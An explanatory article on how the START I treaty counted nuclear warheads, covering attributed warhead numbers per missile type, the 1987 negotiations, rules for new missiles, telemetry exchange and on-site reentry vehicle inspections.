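# START I counting rules and the gap between counted and actual warheads

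## What START I limited and what it meant by a warhead

START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, committed the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) to cutting their long-range nuclear forces. They signed it on 31 July 1991. It entered into force on 5 December 1994, set a deadline of 5 December 2001 for the reductions, and expired on 5 December 2009. These dates come from *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)*, a reference page by the Arms Control Association, a US non-profit.

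START I's best-known limit is 6,000 warheads for each side. Each side counted its missiles and bombers rather than the weapons themselves, multiplied the count for each type by a number the two had agreed beforehand, and added up the results. The warheads in this total were called "attributed" (or "accountable") warheads. The number of actual warheads, meaning the nuclear weapons on the missiles or assigned to the bombers, could be lower or higher, sometimes by thousands.

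### Missiles, bombers and reentry vehicles

START I covered three kinds of carrier, which arms control specialists call delivery vehicles. The treaty annex *Terms and Their Definitions*, available from the U.S. Department of State, defines them.

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. "Ballistic" means it coasts for most of its flight. Most ICBMs stood in silos, which are vertical shafts in the ground with heavy lids, but the Soviet Union also put some on road vehicles and railcars. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) launches from a tube in a submarine's hull. A heavy bomber is an aircraft that can fly more than 8,000 kilometres or is equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs). An ALCM is a small, winged, pilotless craft. The long-range kind can fly more than 600 kilometres, so a crew can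 release it well short of the target.

Counting gets difficult because a missile can carry more than one weapon. The tip of the missile holds one or more reentry vehicles, shells that can survive the fall back through the atmosphere, each with a weapon inside. On many missiles, a small powered platform separates from the last rocket stage, points itself at the first target and releases a reentry vehicle, then adjusts its course before releasing each of the others. This lets one missile hit several separate targets. Engineers call weapons that work this way multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs.

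By the treaty's figures, collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1992), the Soviet SS-25 counted as one warhead and the SS-18 as ten. Among American missiles, the Minuteman II counted as one, the Minuteman III as three and the Peacekeeper as ten. A treaty that capped only the number of missiles would have treated an SS-25 and an SS-18 the same.

Throw-weight is the payload a missile can deliver, including the reentry vehicles, the platform that releases them, the guidance system and any decoys. A heavy ICBM is one with a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms or a launch weight above 106 metric tons. In practice that meant the SS-18, since the United States had no missile that large.

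### What satellites could count

Each side watched the other mainly from outside its territory, with photographic satellites, radars and electronic listening equipment. Treaties call these systems "national technical means of verification" (Woolf 2010, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*). Both countries would have run them for intelligence even without a treaty. Under START I, they promised not to interfere with each other's systems or hide forces in ways that would impede monitoring.

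Delivery vehicles suit this kind of monitoring because they are large and their bases are fixed. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes a US Minuteman silo as about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres across. Digging one produced some 1,100 cubic metres of earth, which left a conspicuous heap. Missile submarines are large metal objects built in a handful of known halls, and they return to known ports. Bombers park at air bases. Even loading a missile is hard to hide. According to an estimate from 2000, lowering an SS-18 into its silo took about 12 hours, with heavy vehicles standing around the site throughout.

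Mobile ICBMs were hard to limit because the Soviet Union had vast areas in which to move and hide them. US negotiators doubted that anyone could count them and at first wanted a ban. The parties settled for a ceiling instead, backed by restrictions on where the launchers could be based, notice of their movements, and permanent monitoring outside a final assembly plant.

Satellite images can't show how many warheads a missile carries. Reentry vehicles sit under a cover at the tip of the missile, and the missile sits under a silo lid or a submarine hatch. From orbit, a silo that holds a Minuteman III with three reentry vehicles looks the same as one that holds a Minuteman III with one. The promise not to conceal forces did not change this, because the parties exempted weather shelters and existing cover and concealment practices at ICBM bases. US and Russian bombers now carry no nuclear weapons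 in peacetime. The weapons are kept in shelters nearby, so photographs of the aircraft don't show them.

Better satellite cameras would not have solved this, because a missile's cover hides its reentry vehicles. An image President Trump published in 2019 revealed that US satellites could pick out details of about 10 centimetres. Morić and Korda propose counting reentry vehicles from space under a future agreement, but the owner would have to take the cover off a missile while a satellite passes overhead. Even then, the image would show how many reentry vehicles there were, but not which held nuclear weapons and which were decoys.

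Each side could listen to the other's flight tests and record how many reentry vehicles a type of missile released. This gave some idea of what the type could carry, but not what a particular missile in a silo was carrying at a given time. Inspectors could look at a chosen missile at short notice, but they checked only a sample.

*Strategic Arms Control After START* (Woolf 2010) explains that the parties wanted to reduce warheads but could not monitor how many each delivery vehicle actually carried. They could identify and count the vehicles themselves, so they did that and assigned each vehicle an agreed number of warheads.

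### The limits

Article II of the treaty sets the central limits (U.S. Department of State, *START Treaty*). The table compares them with the figures for 1 September 1990, the date of the first data the two sides exchanged. The 1990 figures appear in the US government's commentary on the treaty, available online as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*.

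| Item | Limit for each side | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed delivery vehicles | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Heavy ICBMs, within the 1,600 | 154 | 0 | 308 |
| Attributed warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| On ballistic missiles, within the 6,000 | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
| On mobile ICBMs, within the 4,900 | 1,100 | within limit | within limit |
| On heavy ICBMs, within the 4,900 | 1,540 | 0 | 3,080 |
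| Throw-weight of ballistic missiles, in metric tons | 3,600 | 2,361 | 6,626 |

The limit of 1,100 applies to warheads attributed to mobile ICBMs, not to bombers. By coincidence, 1,100 is also the number left for bombers under the overall limit of 6,000 if a side uses its full allowance of 4,900 on missiles. A side with fewer missile warheads could attribute more to bombers.

The table shows that the cuts were uneven. Both sides had to cut their attributed warheads by a little over 40 percent, but the Soviet Union also had to halve its heavy missiles and cut its throw-weight by 46 percent, while the United States was already well below the throw-weight ceiling. The US commentary warns against summarizing the treaty in a single percentage.

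Reductions came in three phases:

- By 5 December 1997, three years after entry into force, each side could have no more than 2,100 delivery vehicles and 9,150 attributed warheads, with at most 8,050 of those on ballistic missiles.
- By 5 December 1999 the figures were 1,900, 7,950 and 6,750.
- By 5 December 2001 the final limits applied in full, including the one on throw-weight, which had no intermediate steps.

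Both countries met the last deadline. Bleek reported in *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions* that they had decommissioned more than 4,000 strategic warheads since 1990. That figure almost certainly refers to attributed warheads, since the baseline data included only those, but it is easily misread as a count of physical bombs.

All of these limits applied to deployed forces, which the negotiators defined broadly. They counted every deployed launcher as holding a missile, even when the missile was away for repair. A new silo counted as loaded once builders had finished the excavation and poured the concrete, or 12 months after digging started, whichever came first. A submarine's tubes counted once the submarine first went into the water. Under these rules, neither side had to look inside a launcher to count it. If a satellite could see a silo, the silo counted, along with the full number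 of warheads assigned to its missile. Article II set no ceiling on nuclear weapons in storage.

### A warhead as a unit of account

START I's annex of definitions describes a warhead as "a unit of account used for counting toward the 6000 maximum aggregate limit", whereas in everyday speech the word means the part of a weapon that explodes. The US commentary on that annex, republished by the Federation of American Scientists as *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, adds that the treaty never uses the term for a physical object. The treaty instead uses "reentry vehicle" for the object on a missile, and "ALCM", "armaments" or "weapons" for the objects on a bomber.

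Under Article III, each reentry vehicle on a missile counts as one warhead. The parties agreed an exception for the Soviet SS-11. Some SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles that could not be aimed separately, but each missile still counted as one warhead. A warhead also need not be nuclear to count. US negotiators wrote the definition of a reentry vehicle to include non-nuclear ones, so that neither side could take missiles out of the count by declaring that they carried conventional explosives.

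Suppose the two sides agree to attribute six warheads to a hypothetical missile, and one side deploys 50 of these missiles in silos. The treaty count for them is 50 times 6, or 300 warheads.

Suppose the owner puts only four reentry vehicles on each of the 50 missiles. The actual number is 200, so the count of 300 is too high by 100. If ten of the missiles are then out of their silos for repair, the actual number on deployed missiles drops to 160, but the count is still 300. Suppose instead that crews fit eight reentry vehicles on each missile. The actual number is then 400, and the count is too low by 100. A satellite could not see any of these changes once the work is done and the silo lids are shut.

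A side could lawfully put fewer reentry vehicles on a missile than the attributed number, but carrying more was a violation, which short-notice inspections were partly meant to catch. If a party kept the rules, its count of missile warheads could therefore be too high but, except for the SS-11, not too low. Bomber weapons were undercounted by design. The commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists says their actual number would "almost certainly" be higher than the attributed number. Because the 6,000 limit covered missiles and bombers together, a total could include both an overcount and an undercount, and nobody could tell from the total alone how large each was.

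At the treaty's last data exchange, in July 2009, the United States had more than 5,900 attributed warheads but actually deployed about 2,200, according to the Arms Control Association.

Four rules determined how far the counted number of warheads could differ from the actual number. The Memorandum of Understanding (MOU), the database attached to the treaty, assigned each existing type of missile a fixed number of warheads, which applied to every deployed missile of that type. Bombers counted for fewer weapons than they could carry. Under a rule called downloading, a side could remove reentry vehicles from certain types of missile and claim a lower attributed number for them. Separate ceilings on heavy ICBMs and on total throw-weight limited the missiles with the most room for extra warheads.

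## How each existing missile type was given a fixed number of warheads

To count a side's missile warheads under START I, officials started with its launchers: silos, mobile launchers and submarine tubes. Article III treats a deployed missile and its launcher as one unit, and the launcher counts as loaded even when it is empty.

On its own, this presumption would have counted some missiles twice. If a crew moved an ICBM from its silo to a workshop, the silo would still count as loaded, and the missile could also count as a spare. According to the US commentary on the treaty, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators avoided this by counting the missile as still in its silo, as long as it stayed at the same base and no other missile had taken its place. The same rule applied to a missile unloaded from a submarine, except that it had to be at a site where the treaty allowed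 spare submarine missiles, or on its way to one.

The official then looked up the missile's type. "Existing types" were those that either side had deployed when they signed the treaty. The MOU gives one number for each, and by signing it the two sides accepted these numbers, so nobody had to calculate them later. Neither side could raise a number afterwards, and a side could lower one only under the downloading rule. The last step was to multiply and add:

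attributed missile warheads = sum, over all types, of (deployed launchers of that type × MOU number for that type)

The Federation of American Scientists lists 18 existing missile types, six American and 12 Soviet. The Soviet missiles have Western designations, in which "N" marks a naval missile.

| Missile | Launched from | Attributed warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
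| Minuteman II | Silo | 1 |
| Minuteman III | Silo | 3 |
| Peacekeeper (MX) | Silo | 10 |
| Poseidon | Submarine | 10 |
| Trident I | Submarine | 8 |
| Trident II | Submarine | 8 |
| **Soviet Union** | | |
| SS-11 | Silo | 1 |
| SS-13 | Silo | 1 |
| SS-17 | Silo | 4 |
| SS-18 | Silo | 10 |
| SS-19 | Silo | 6 |
| SS-24 | Silo or mobile launcher | 10 |
| SS-25 | Mobile launcher | 1 |
| SS-N-6 | Submarine | 1 |
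| SS-N-8 | Submarine | 1 |
| SS-N-18 | Submarine | 3 (originally 7) |
| SS-N-20 | Submarine | 10 |
| SS-N-23 | Submarine | 4 |

### The sum for a real force

Norris and Cochran (1990), in *Making A Virtue of Necessity*, a working paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated both arsenals as they stood in the middle of 1990. They put the American ICBM force at 450 Minuteman IIs, 500 Minuteman IIIs and 50 Peacekeepers. The treaty count for that force is:

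(450 × 1) + (500 × 3) + (50 × 10) = 450 + 1,500 + 500 = 2,450

On the Soviet side they listed 360 SS-11s, 60 SS-13s, 100 SS-17s, 308 SS-18s, 300 SS-19s, 58 SS-24s and 170 SS-25s. The sum is:

360 + 60 + 400 + 3,080 + 1,800 + 580 + 170 = 6,450

The Soviet Union had about a third more ICBMs than the United States but well over twice as many warheads attributed to them. The SS-18 alone accounted for nearly half of the attributed Soviet ICBM warheads.

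The loaded-launcher presumption could add hundreds of warheads to the submarine count. The official US total for September 1990 was 8,210 missile warheads. If the ICBM figure was still 2,450 by then, submarines accounted for 5,760. Norris and Cochran's list of submarine missiles adds up to 5,024, which is 736 lower. They listed just one Trident II submarine, with 24 tubes. Three more of these would add 576 warheads, and one more 16-tube Poseidon submarine would add 160, for a total of exactly 736. The official count probably included these four submarines because the treaty counted a submarine's tubes from the day it first entered the water, well before it went on patrol.

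### The earlier rule in SALT II

START I took the idea of giving all missiles of a type the same number of warheads from SALT II, which the two countries signed in Vienna in June 1979 and the US Senate never ratified. SALT II, whose text is available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), limited launchers but not the total number of warheads. It set a separate ceiling of 1,200 on launchers of missiles with MIRVs. Once a side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher for that type counted towards the 1,200, even if some of the missiles carried a single reentry vehicle.

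The negotiators also limited how many reentry vehicles each missile could carry, to keep the two sides from getting around the launcher limits. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more reentry vehicles than the most it had tested on that type by 1 May 1979. An agreed statement lists these maximums for seven types, including two American submarine missiles and one Soviet one. The table compares them with the numbers the two governments agreed on for START I in December 1987.

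| Missile | Most reentry vehicles tested by May 1979 | Attributed warheads, December 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 7 | 3 |
| Poseidon | 14 | 10 |
| Trident I | 7 | 8 |
| SS-17 | 4 | 4 |
| SS-18 | 10 | 10 |
| SS-19 | 6 | 6 |
| SS-N-18 | 7 | 7 |

The two columns match for all four Soviet types but for none of the American ones, so the choice between the two rules mattered little to the Soviet Union but a great deal to the United States. If START I had kept the SALT II maximums, 500 Minuteman IIIs would have counted as 3,500 warheads instead of 1,500. The United States stated in SALT II that it had never deployed the missile with more than three reentry vehicles and had no plans to do so.

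Trident I is an exception because its test figure was too low. According to a State Department note in *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics-United States; Salt II Treaty and Related Documents* (1979), the figure of seven included only reentry vehicles that the missile had actually released. In a flight test, a missile can also simulate a release by performing the same steps without releasing anything. Counting simulated releases would have raised the figure to eight, the number the designers intended and the Navy planned to deploy. Simulated releases did count for tests after 1 May 1979.

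### Trident II: eight or twelve?

In 1987 the old rule threatened to cause a bigger problem for the United States. The Navy was developing two versions of Trident II, one with eight large warheads for attacking very hard targets such as newer Soviet silos, and the other with twelve smaller warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Tests Could Complicate Arms Talks* reported that the Navy flew the missile in September 1987 with the equivalent of ten warheads and planned a November test with the equivalent of twelve. Meanwhile, Soviet negotiators were asking to count every new missile as carrying the most warheads its owner had tested it with.

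The State Department opposed the tests. The Navy reportedly did too, fearing it would end up with up to a third fewer submarines than it wanted. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger overrode them. He called the SALT II rule "silly" and said many missiles carry fewer warheads than their owners have tested, because a lighter load gives longer range and often better accuracy. He wanted treaties to count the actual number of warheads on a missile.

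According to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Trident II Missile Test Program* (1987), counting Trident II at eight warheads after a full set of twelve-warhead tests would leave the United States with a proven way to add four warheads to each missile. It could add them secretly, or it could "break out" by suddenly leaving the treaty and loading them before the other side could respond. The office expected the Soviet Union to resist this count strongly.

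If the parties counted the missile at twelve warheads, a submarine with 24 tubes would use up 288 warheads of the allowance instead of 192. The analysts thought that, under the lower of the ceilings then under discussion, this might leave the United States with a quarter to a third of its existing number of missile submarines, and a small fleet is easier to hunt down. If the Navy still wanted some missiles with eight large warheads, each would count as twelve, adding four warheads that did not exist. The analysts called these "phantom" warheads and estimated that there might be 400 to 900 of them, from roughly 100 to 225 missiles counted this way.

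They did not think the phantom warheads would matter much militarily. By their calculation, even after a large Soviet attack, having fewer real warheads would reduce the share of targets US missiles could destroy by no more than ten percentage points. They expected the bigger effect to be political, since the United States could end up with fewer real missile warheads than the Soviet Union under limits that were supposed to be equal.

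The analysts also considered cancelling the twelve-warhead tests, which would have made a count of eight warheads per missile easier to defend. By then the Navy had flown seven of 30 planned test flights, only one of them with the twelve-warhead version. But a second was imminent, and the analysts conceded that even one or two such tests, combined with computer modelling, might be enough to make the Soviet side suspicious.

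### The December 1987 summit

While Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Washington from 7 to 10 December 1987, a working group under Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, negotiated the details. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published the American record of the 9 December session as a *Memorandum of Conversation*.

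Both sides wanted a single warhead number for each missile type, but they disagreed about how to set it. The Soviet draft listed some numbers, specified that flight tests would determine them, and left the number for Trident II blank. Nitze proposed instead that each side declare a number for each of its existing types and let the other side check it through inspections. Admiral John Howe described how this might work. A Soviet inspector would pick a submarine and a tube, the Americans would remove the missile from that tube and take it to a facility, and the inspector would confirm that it had no more warheads than the agreed number.

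Akhromeyev called this excellent but raised an objection. Suppose the United States tested its MX missile with 10, 12 or even 14 warheads and then declared it at 10. He said inspections would keep everyone to the declared number while relations were good. If relations turned bad, the United States would have a missile that it knew could carry more, and could load the extra warheads quickly. He asked why a country would test a missile with 12 or 14 warheads if it meant to deploy it with 10.

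Howe granted the point in theory, but replied that the United States wanted to remain free to modernize its missiles and test them with more warheads than it deployed. If it ever deployed more, he said, it would declare the new number. He added that missiles can generally carry more warheads than they have been tested with, and that adding warheads is not always militarily worthwhile. If missiles can carry more than they have been tested with, a number based on tests does not rule out breakout either, but Akhromeyev was still right that a side would have more confidence in a load it had already flown.

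Ronald Lehman, another American negotiator, suggested settling the warhead numbers for existing types by declaration and leaving future types for later. He said an inspection might find a Minuteman III with two warheads, but never one with more than three. Akhromeyev said he still did not see why the United States needed the right to test missiles with more warheads than it declared. But he offered a sentence under which a side that wanted to put more warheads on its missiles would inform the other.

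A second *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian covers a later session, where the draft text no longer mentioned flight tests as the source of the numbers. Under the draft, the sides would develop procedures for verifying the number of warheads on each type and would notify each other before changing it. All six American numbers were filled in, including eight for Trident II. The Soviet list still had blanks for the SS-11, the SS-13 and the submarine missiles, and it omitted the SS-N-23. Nitze asked for the figures by morning, and Akhromeyev promised an answer.

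The joint statement of 10 December (Reagan Library, 1987) has the complete list, which also includes the submarine-launched SS-N-17, not among the 18 types above, at one warhead. The treaty's numbers for existing types all come from this list, except the SS-N-18's. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's documents on the later negotiations treats the statement as the foundation on which the Bush administration built START I.

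Akhromeyev eventually got part of what he wanted. Under the final treaty, neither side could produce, flight-test or deploy a missile with more than its attributed number of warheads. The ban did not cover earlier tests. In 1990 The Washington Post reported that the negotiators had agreed to count two missiles, Trident II and the Soviet SS-N-23, at fewer warheads than the most their owners had tested them with.

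### Why a number per type, and what it cost

Counting the actual warheads on each missile, as Weinberger suggested, would have been more accurate but seems unworkable. The two countries had nearly 3,900 long-range missiles between them, by Norris and Cochran's figures. Inspectors would have had to uncover every one, including those on submarines at sea, and a crew could have changed the number of warheads the day after the inspectors left.

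With a fixed number of warheads assigned to each missile type, each side needed only to count the launchers it could see, and inspectors needed only to confirm that a missile they picked carried no more than the number assigned to its type. This particularly helped the United States, which could keep Minuteman III at its actual load of three warheads even though it had earlier been tested with seven. The Soviet Union gave up warhead counts based on flight tests, which it could monitor from outside the United States, but gained the right to inspect American missiles.

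The counted total did not reflect differences between missiles of the same type or any spare capacity. Trident II is the clearest case of spare capacity. Each missile counted as eight warheads, although the Navy had designed a version for twelve. A fully loaded 24-tube submarine could in principle have gone from 192 warheads to 288 if the United States had left the treaty and fitted the twelve-warhead version.

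The parties wrote the exception for the SS-11 into the Third Agreed Statement, one of a set of clarifications annexed to the treaty. It caused an undercount, whereas phantom warheads caused an overcount. Norris and Cochran estimated that 210 of the 360 SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles each and the other 150 carried one. Each set of three counted as one warhead because the missile could not aim them separately. By that estimate, the SS-11 force carried 780 reentry vehicles but counted as 360 warheads, a difference of 420.

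The SS-11 counted as one warhead even though it carried several reentry vehicles, because they could not be aimed separately. This exception was a concession to an old missile. The Soviet Union had more than 1,000 SS-11s deployed at the peak in 1973 and was steadily withdrawing them, and Norris and Cochran expected all the rest to go under START I. If either side built a new missile of this kind, each reentry vehicle would count. According to the US commentary, the SS-11 was the only existing type with such reentry vehicles, but Norris and Cochran's table lists two on the submarine-launched SS-N-6, which also counted as one warhead. If the table is right, another 192 reentry vehicles went uncounted, but the commentary is later and was written with access to the official Soviet data.

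### The Navy's attempt to count Trident II as six

Even with Trident II lowered from twelve warheads to eight, the Navy's planned fleet would have used most of the 4,900 warheads the treaty allowed on all ballistic missiles. The Navy was planning for about 20 submarines with 24 tubes each. At eight warheads per missile, a fleet of 21 would have counted as 4,032 warheads, leaving only 868 for ICBMs, which at the time accounted for 2,450.

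Norris and Cochran report that the Navy proposed lowering the number from eight to six. The arithmetic shows what it stood to gain:

- At six warheads per missile, 21 submarines with 24 missiles each come to 3,024.
- At eight, the Navy could reach the same 3,024 with 21 submarines only by using 18 tubes on each. Norris and Cochran describe the remedy as filling the other six with concrete.
- At eight and with all 24 tubes in use, a limit of 3,024 would allow 15 submarines.

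Naval writers were discussing the same trade-off in public. According to a letter in the journal of the Naval Submarine League, an American association of submarine supporters, the country could have 16 Trident submarines if each carried 20 missiles, or 18 if each carried 18. The letter also mentioned a proposal for counting rules that would make it easier to deploy Trident missiles with fewer than eight warheads, but found none of the options ideal.

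Norris and Cochran call the Navy's proposal a "particularly egregious" way of discounting weapons. That seems a little unfair if the ban on exceeding the attributed number was going to apply to Trident II as well. The Navy would then have had to take two reentry vehicles off every missile, and the count of six would have been correct. The count would have left out the room to put them back, a total of 1,008 places on 504 missiles.

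The other Navy example challenged the presumption that launchers are loaded. Several submarines are always in the shipyard for overhaul, so the Navy wanted to exclude up to 72 of their tubes from the count. That equals three Trident submarines, or 576 warheads at eight per missile. The Soviet side had reportedly agreed to exempt between 48 and 72 tubes.

The treaty included neither change. Article III has no exception for submarines in overhaul, and the MOU lists Trident II at eight warheads. The number was still eight in November 2005, when the United States assured the treaty's joint commission that none of its Trident IIs had more than eight reentry vehicles or would have more while START I was in force (Department of Defense, *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs*, 2005).

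## How new missiles were counted and how the numbers were checked

The December 1987 list settled the numbers for missiles that already existed. For new types, the treaty counts each missile as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles its owner has flight-tested on that type (Article III, paragraph 4(b), in the text published by the U.S. Department of State).

Each missile of a new type was counted with the highest number of reentry vehicles flown on that type, so a single flight could set the number. If a side flew a new missile nine times with six reentry vehicles and once with ten, every deployed missile of that type counted as ten. Soviet negotiators had wanted this method for every missile in 1987. Limiting it to new types made it much less of a disadvantage for the United States, because Trident II was on the list of existing types and kept its count of eight.

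Paragraph 4(c) adds simulated releases to real ones, as SALT II did for tests after May 1979. A missile that releases three reentry vehicles and simulates five more releases on the same flight counts as having been tested with eight.

The rules made an exception for decoys, which a platform could also release. Releasing a decoy did not count if the platform used a different procedure from the one it used for reentry vehicles. If the procedures were the same, the other side could not tell the releases apart from a distance, so each decoy release counted as a warhead.

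### The 40 percent rule

The flight-test rule had an obvious weakness. A side could build a missile with room for eight reentry vehicles, test it with only two and have it counted as two. It could load the other six in a crisis. The negotiators therefore added a minimum based on how much the missile could lift:

minimum number = (40 percent of the missile's throw-weight) ÷ (weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type), rounded down

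The missile counted as this minimum or as the number from its flight tests, whichever was higher.

The US commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists works through a hypothetical new ICBM with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms, whose lightest tested reentry vehicle weighs 100 kilograms. Forty percent of 1,100 is 440. Dividing by 100 gives 4.4, which rounds down to 4. If the owner had tested this missile with only two reentry vehicles, it would still count as four. If the owner had tested it with six, it would count as six. (The treaty's wording is "the nearest integer that is smaller than the result", so an exact 4 would apparently become 3.)

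The Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent so that no missile would be counted as carrying more warheads than it could. According to the commentary, modern missiles use roughly half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles and the rest for fuel, guidance and the platform that releases them, which would suggest 50 percent. But some Soviet designs were inefficient and might use less than half. In the example, 50 percent would give 5.5, or five warheads. If the missile could devote only 440 kilograms to reentry vehicles, it would have room for just four, and the count would be one too high.

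The drawback of the lower figure was that an efficient missile with the same throw-weight could carry five 100-kilogram reentry vehicles and still count as carrying four, as long as its owner never tested it with five.

The rule also covered new missiles with a single reentry vehicle. If that reentry vehicle weighed less than a fifth of the throw-weight, the missile counted as at least two warheads under the formula, even though it carried one. For a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms, the threshold was 220 kilograms. A side that wanted a new missile to count as one warhead therefore had to give it a fairly heavy reentry vehicle or a small throw-weight.

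The formula still took the weight of the reentry vehicle from tests. If the owner of the 1,100-kilogram missile tested it only with 200-kilogram reentry vehicles, the result would be 2.2, and the minimum would fall to two. The owner might have lighter ones in storage, but loading four of them would break the treaty and mean relying on a combination it had never flown.

The 40 percent rule did not automatically apply to a missile with what the treaty calls a "front section of a fundamentally new design." The front section, at the tip of the missile, holds the reentry vehicles and the equipment for releasing them. It qualified only if it lacked the essential features of every design for multiple reentry vehicles that either side had tested or deployed by the time the treaty entered into force. The two sides would then decide whether the rule should apply in the Joint Compliance and Inspection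 Commission, which they had set up to settle questions about the treaty. Until they agreed, only the flight-test number counted.

This could have become a loophole, because a side satisfied with its flight-test number had no reason to hurry the talks. The negotiators limited this risk by allowing each side at most two such missile types over the life of the treaty.

### Sharing flight-test data

Once a missile type was assigned a number of warheads, neither side could test or deploy it with more. To enforce this, each side had to know what happened on the other's test flights.

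A missile under test carries instruments that measure its performance and radio the data, called telemetry, to the ground. Each side had long intercepted the other's telemetry, but a country could prevent this by encrypting the signal or recording the data on board instead of transmitting it. Article X of START I required each side to broadcast the data and banned encryption, with some exceptions. Each side also had to give the other recordings of its test data and enough explanation to interpret them.

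Among other data, the sides exchanged an acceleration profile, a record of how the missile's speed changed over the flight. The platform has to manoeuvre between releases, and it gets lighter with each release, so the same thrust accelerates it faster. The profile therefore gives clues to both the number of releases and the weight of what the missile was carrying.

The parties spent years settling the practical details. The US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) is part of a collection of statements made in the joint commission up to 2002. In October 1996 the parties confirmed how to complain about tapes that were incomplete or too poor to process. They also agreed that tapes were free, as the treaty already stated, and that they would not reopen bills already paid. In March 1998 they agreed that a profile would start no later than first-stage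 ignition and would cover the periods when the platform was accelerating. That July they agreed to fill any gaps with engineering estimates, marked as such.

All this helped establish what a type of missile had done in tests, but inspectors had to examine a particular missile in its silo to find out whether it carried more warheads than the treaty counted for it.

### How an inspection worked

The US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allowed each side ten reentry vehicle inspections a year, with no more than two at any one base. These inspections could begin on 28 June 1995, 205 days after the treaty entered into force. Each inspection normally covered one missile.

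The procedure revealed the target in stages, so that the host had little time to prepare:

1. The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was coming. It named the airport but not the base or the type of inspection.
2. Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team named the base. Within an hour, the host had to stop work there. Crews could not open closed silo doors or submarine hatches, start removing front sections, or move mobile launchers and submarines away.
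3. The host had nine hours to bring the team to the base. After a briefing of up to an hour, the team leader picked the launcher.
4. The host then took the inspectors to it, within three hours for a submarine tube and eight for a silo.

A host hiding overloaded missiles would have had at least 20 hours' warning that inspectors might visit one of its bases. It would not have known which one until just before the freeze, so it would have had to correct every overloaded missile at every base.

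At a silo, the inspectors could check the coordinates with a satellite receiver, because silos look similar from the ground. They then stood within 50 metres and watched the rim while the crew opened the door, to make sure nobody took a reentry vehicle out. They could look inside any vehicle the crew used. If the crew prepared the front section in a building, the inspectors searched the room first and either watched the exits or sealed them.

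The host removed the shroud, the outer casing at the tip of the missile, and could then cover what was underneath. The inspectors saw the covers beforehand and could measure the hard ones. According to the US State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections*, they could then look at the covered front section for up to 15 minutes, from a spot the host chose no more than five metres away. They could not use cameras but could ask the host to photograph anything in doubt.

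Submarines took more work to inspect. The US Navy's fleet instruction *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Compliance and Implementation* (2005) describes inspections at the two American missile submarine bases, in Georgia and Washington State. If the submarine had to move to the wharf where crews handle missiles, the inspectors kept the chosen tube in sight, from a small boat if necessary. They could go on deck but not below. The Navy accepted that an inspection might delay a patrol, and warned commanders to think carefully before doing anything sensitive while the inspectors were on the waterfront.

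The instruction required the cover to let inspectors confirm that the missile carried no more than its attributed number of reentry vehicles, while hiding their dimensions and other characteristics. An expert can learn a good deal about a weapon from the shape and size of its reentry vehicle, and neither side wanted to reveal that information.

### What ten inspections a year could show

Ten missiles a year is a small sample from a force of more than a thousand. If a side had overloaded one missile in ten, and inspectors picked at random, the chance that none of the ten would be overloaded is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The inspectors would thus have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one in the first year and an 88 percent chance within two years. If only one missile in a hundred was overloaded, the chance of finding one in any given year falls to just under 10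 percent.

These figures are somewhat generous, because inspectors could not choose submarines at sea or in dry dock and could visit each base only twice a year. Still, a side would have had to overload many missiles to gain a real military advantage, and cheating on that scale would have been risky.

START I inspections could not produce a national total of actual warheads, because inspectors reported only whether a missile's front section held more reentry vehicles than its attributed number. A Minuteman III passed whether it carried one reentry vehicle or three. Under New START, the successor treaty of 2010, inspectors count the reentry vehicles on a missile, and if the host uses covers, each reentry vehicle must have its own, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

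### Proving that an object was not a reentry vehicle

The front section might also hold other objects, such as a decoy or similarly shaped equipment. If the inspectors saw too many objects, the host could declare that one was not a reentry vehicle, but had to prove this to their satisfaction. If the host failed, the question went into the inspection report as an unresolved ambiguity.

The treaty does not say what would prove that an object was not a reentry vehicle. According to the US commentary on the inspection annexes, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, showing that the object gave off no radiation was not enough. A reentry vehicle counted whether or not it held a nuclear weapon, and one that was empty or held conventional explosives would pass a radiation test.

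The United States evidently had some doubts about how Russia would apply this. In December 1995 it told the joint commission it was pleased that Russia had confirmed the host had to provide the proof, and added that the host could do so without any special procedures in the treaty.

Radiation could still be useful evidence. The parties later agreed on detailed instructions for neutron detectors, set out in the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. Plutonium gives off neutrons, which are hard to shield. But a detector also picks up some neutrons from its surroundings, so the operators needed a threshold. They first took two readings at least ten metres from the object and averaged them to get the background, B. The threshold was:

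B + 4 × √B, rounded up

With a background of 100 counts, the threshold is 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. Such random counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, here 10, so a harmless object would very rarely exceed the threshold by chance. The host's escorts operated the detector while the inspectors watched. Each reading took 150 or 1,000 seconds, according to the equipment list in the US State Department's *Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*.

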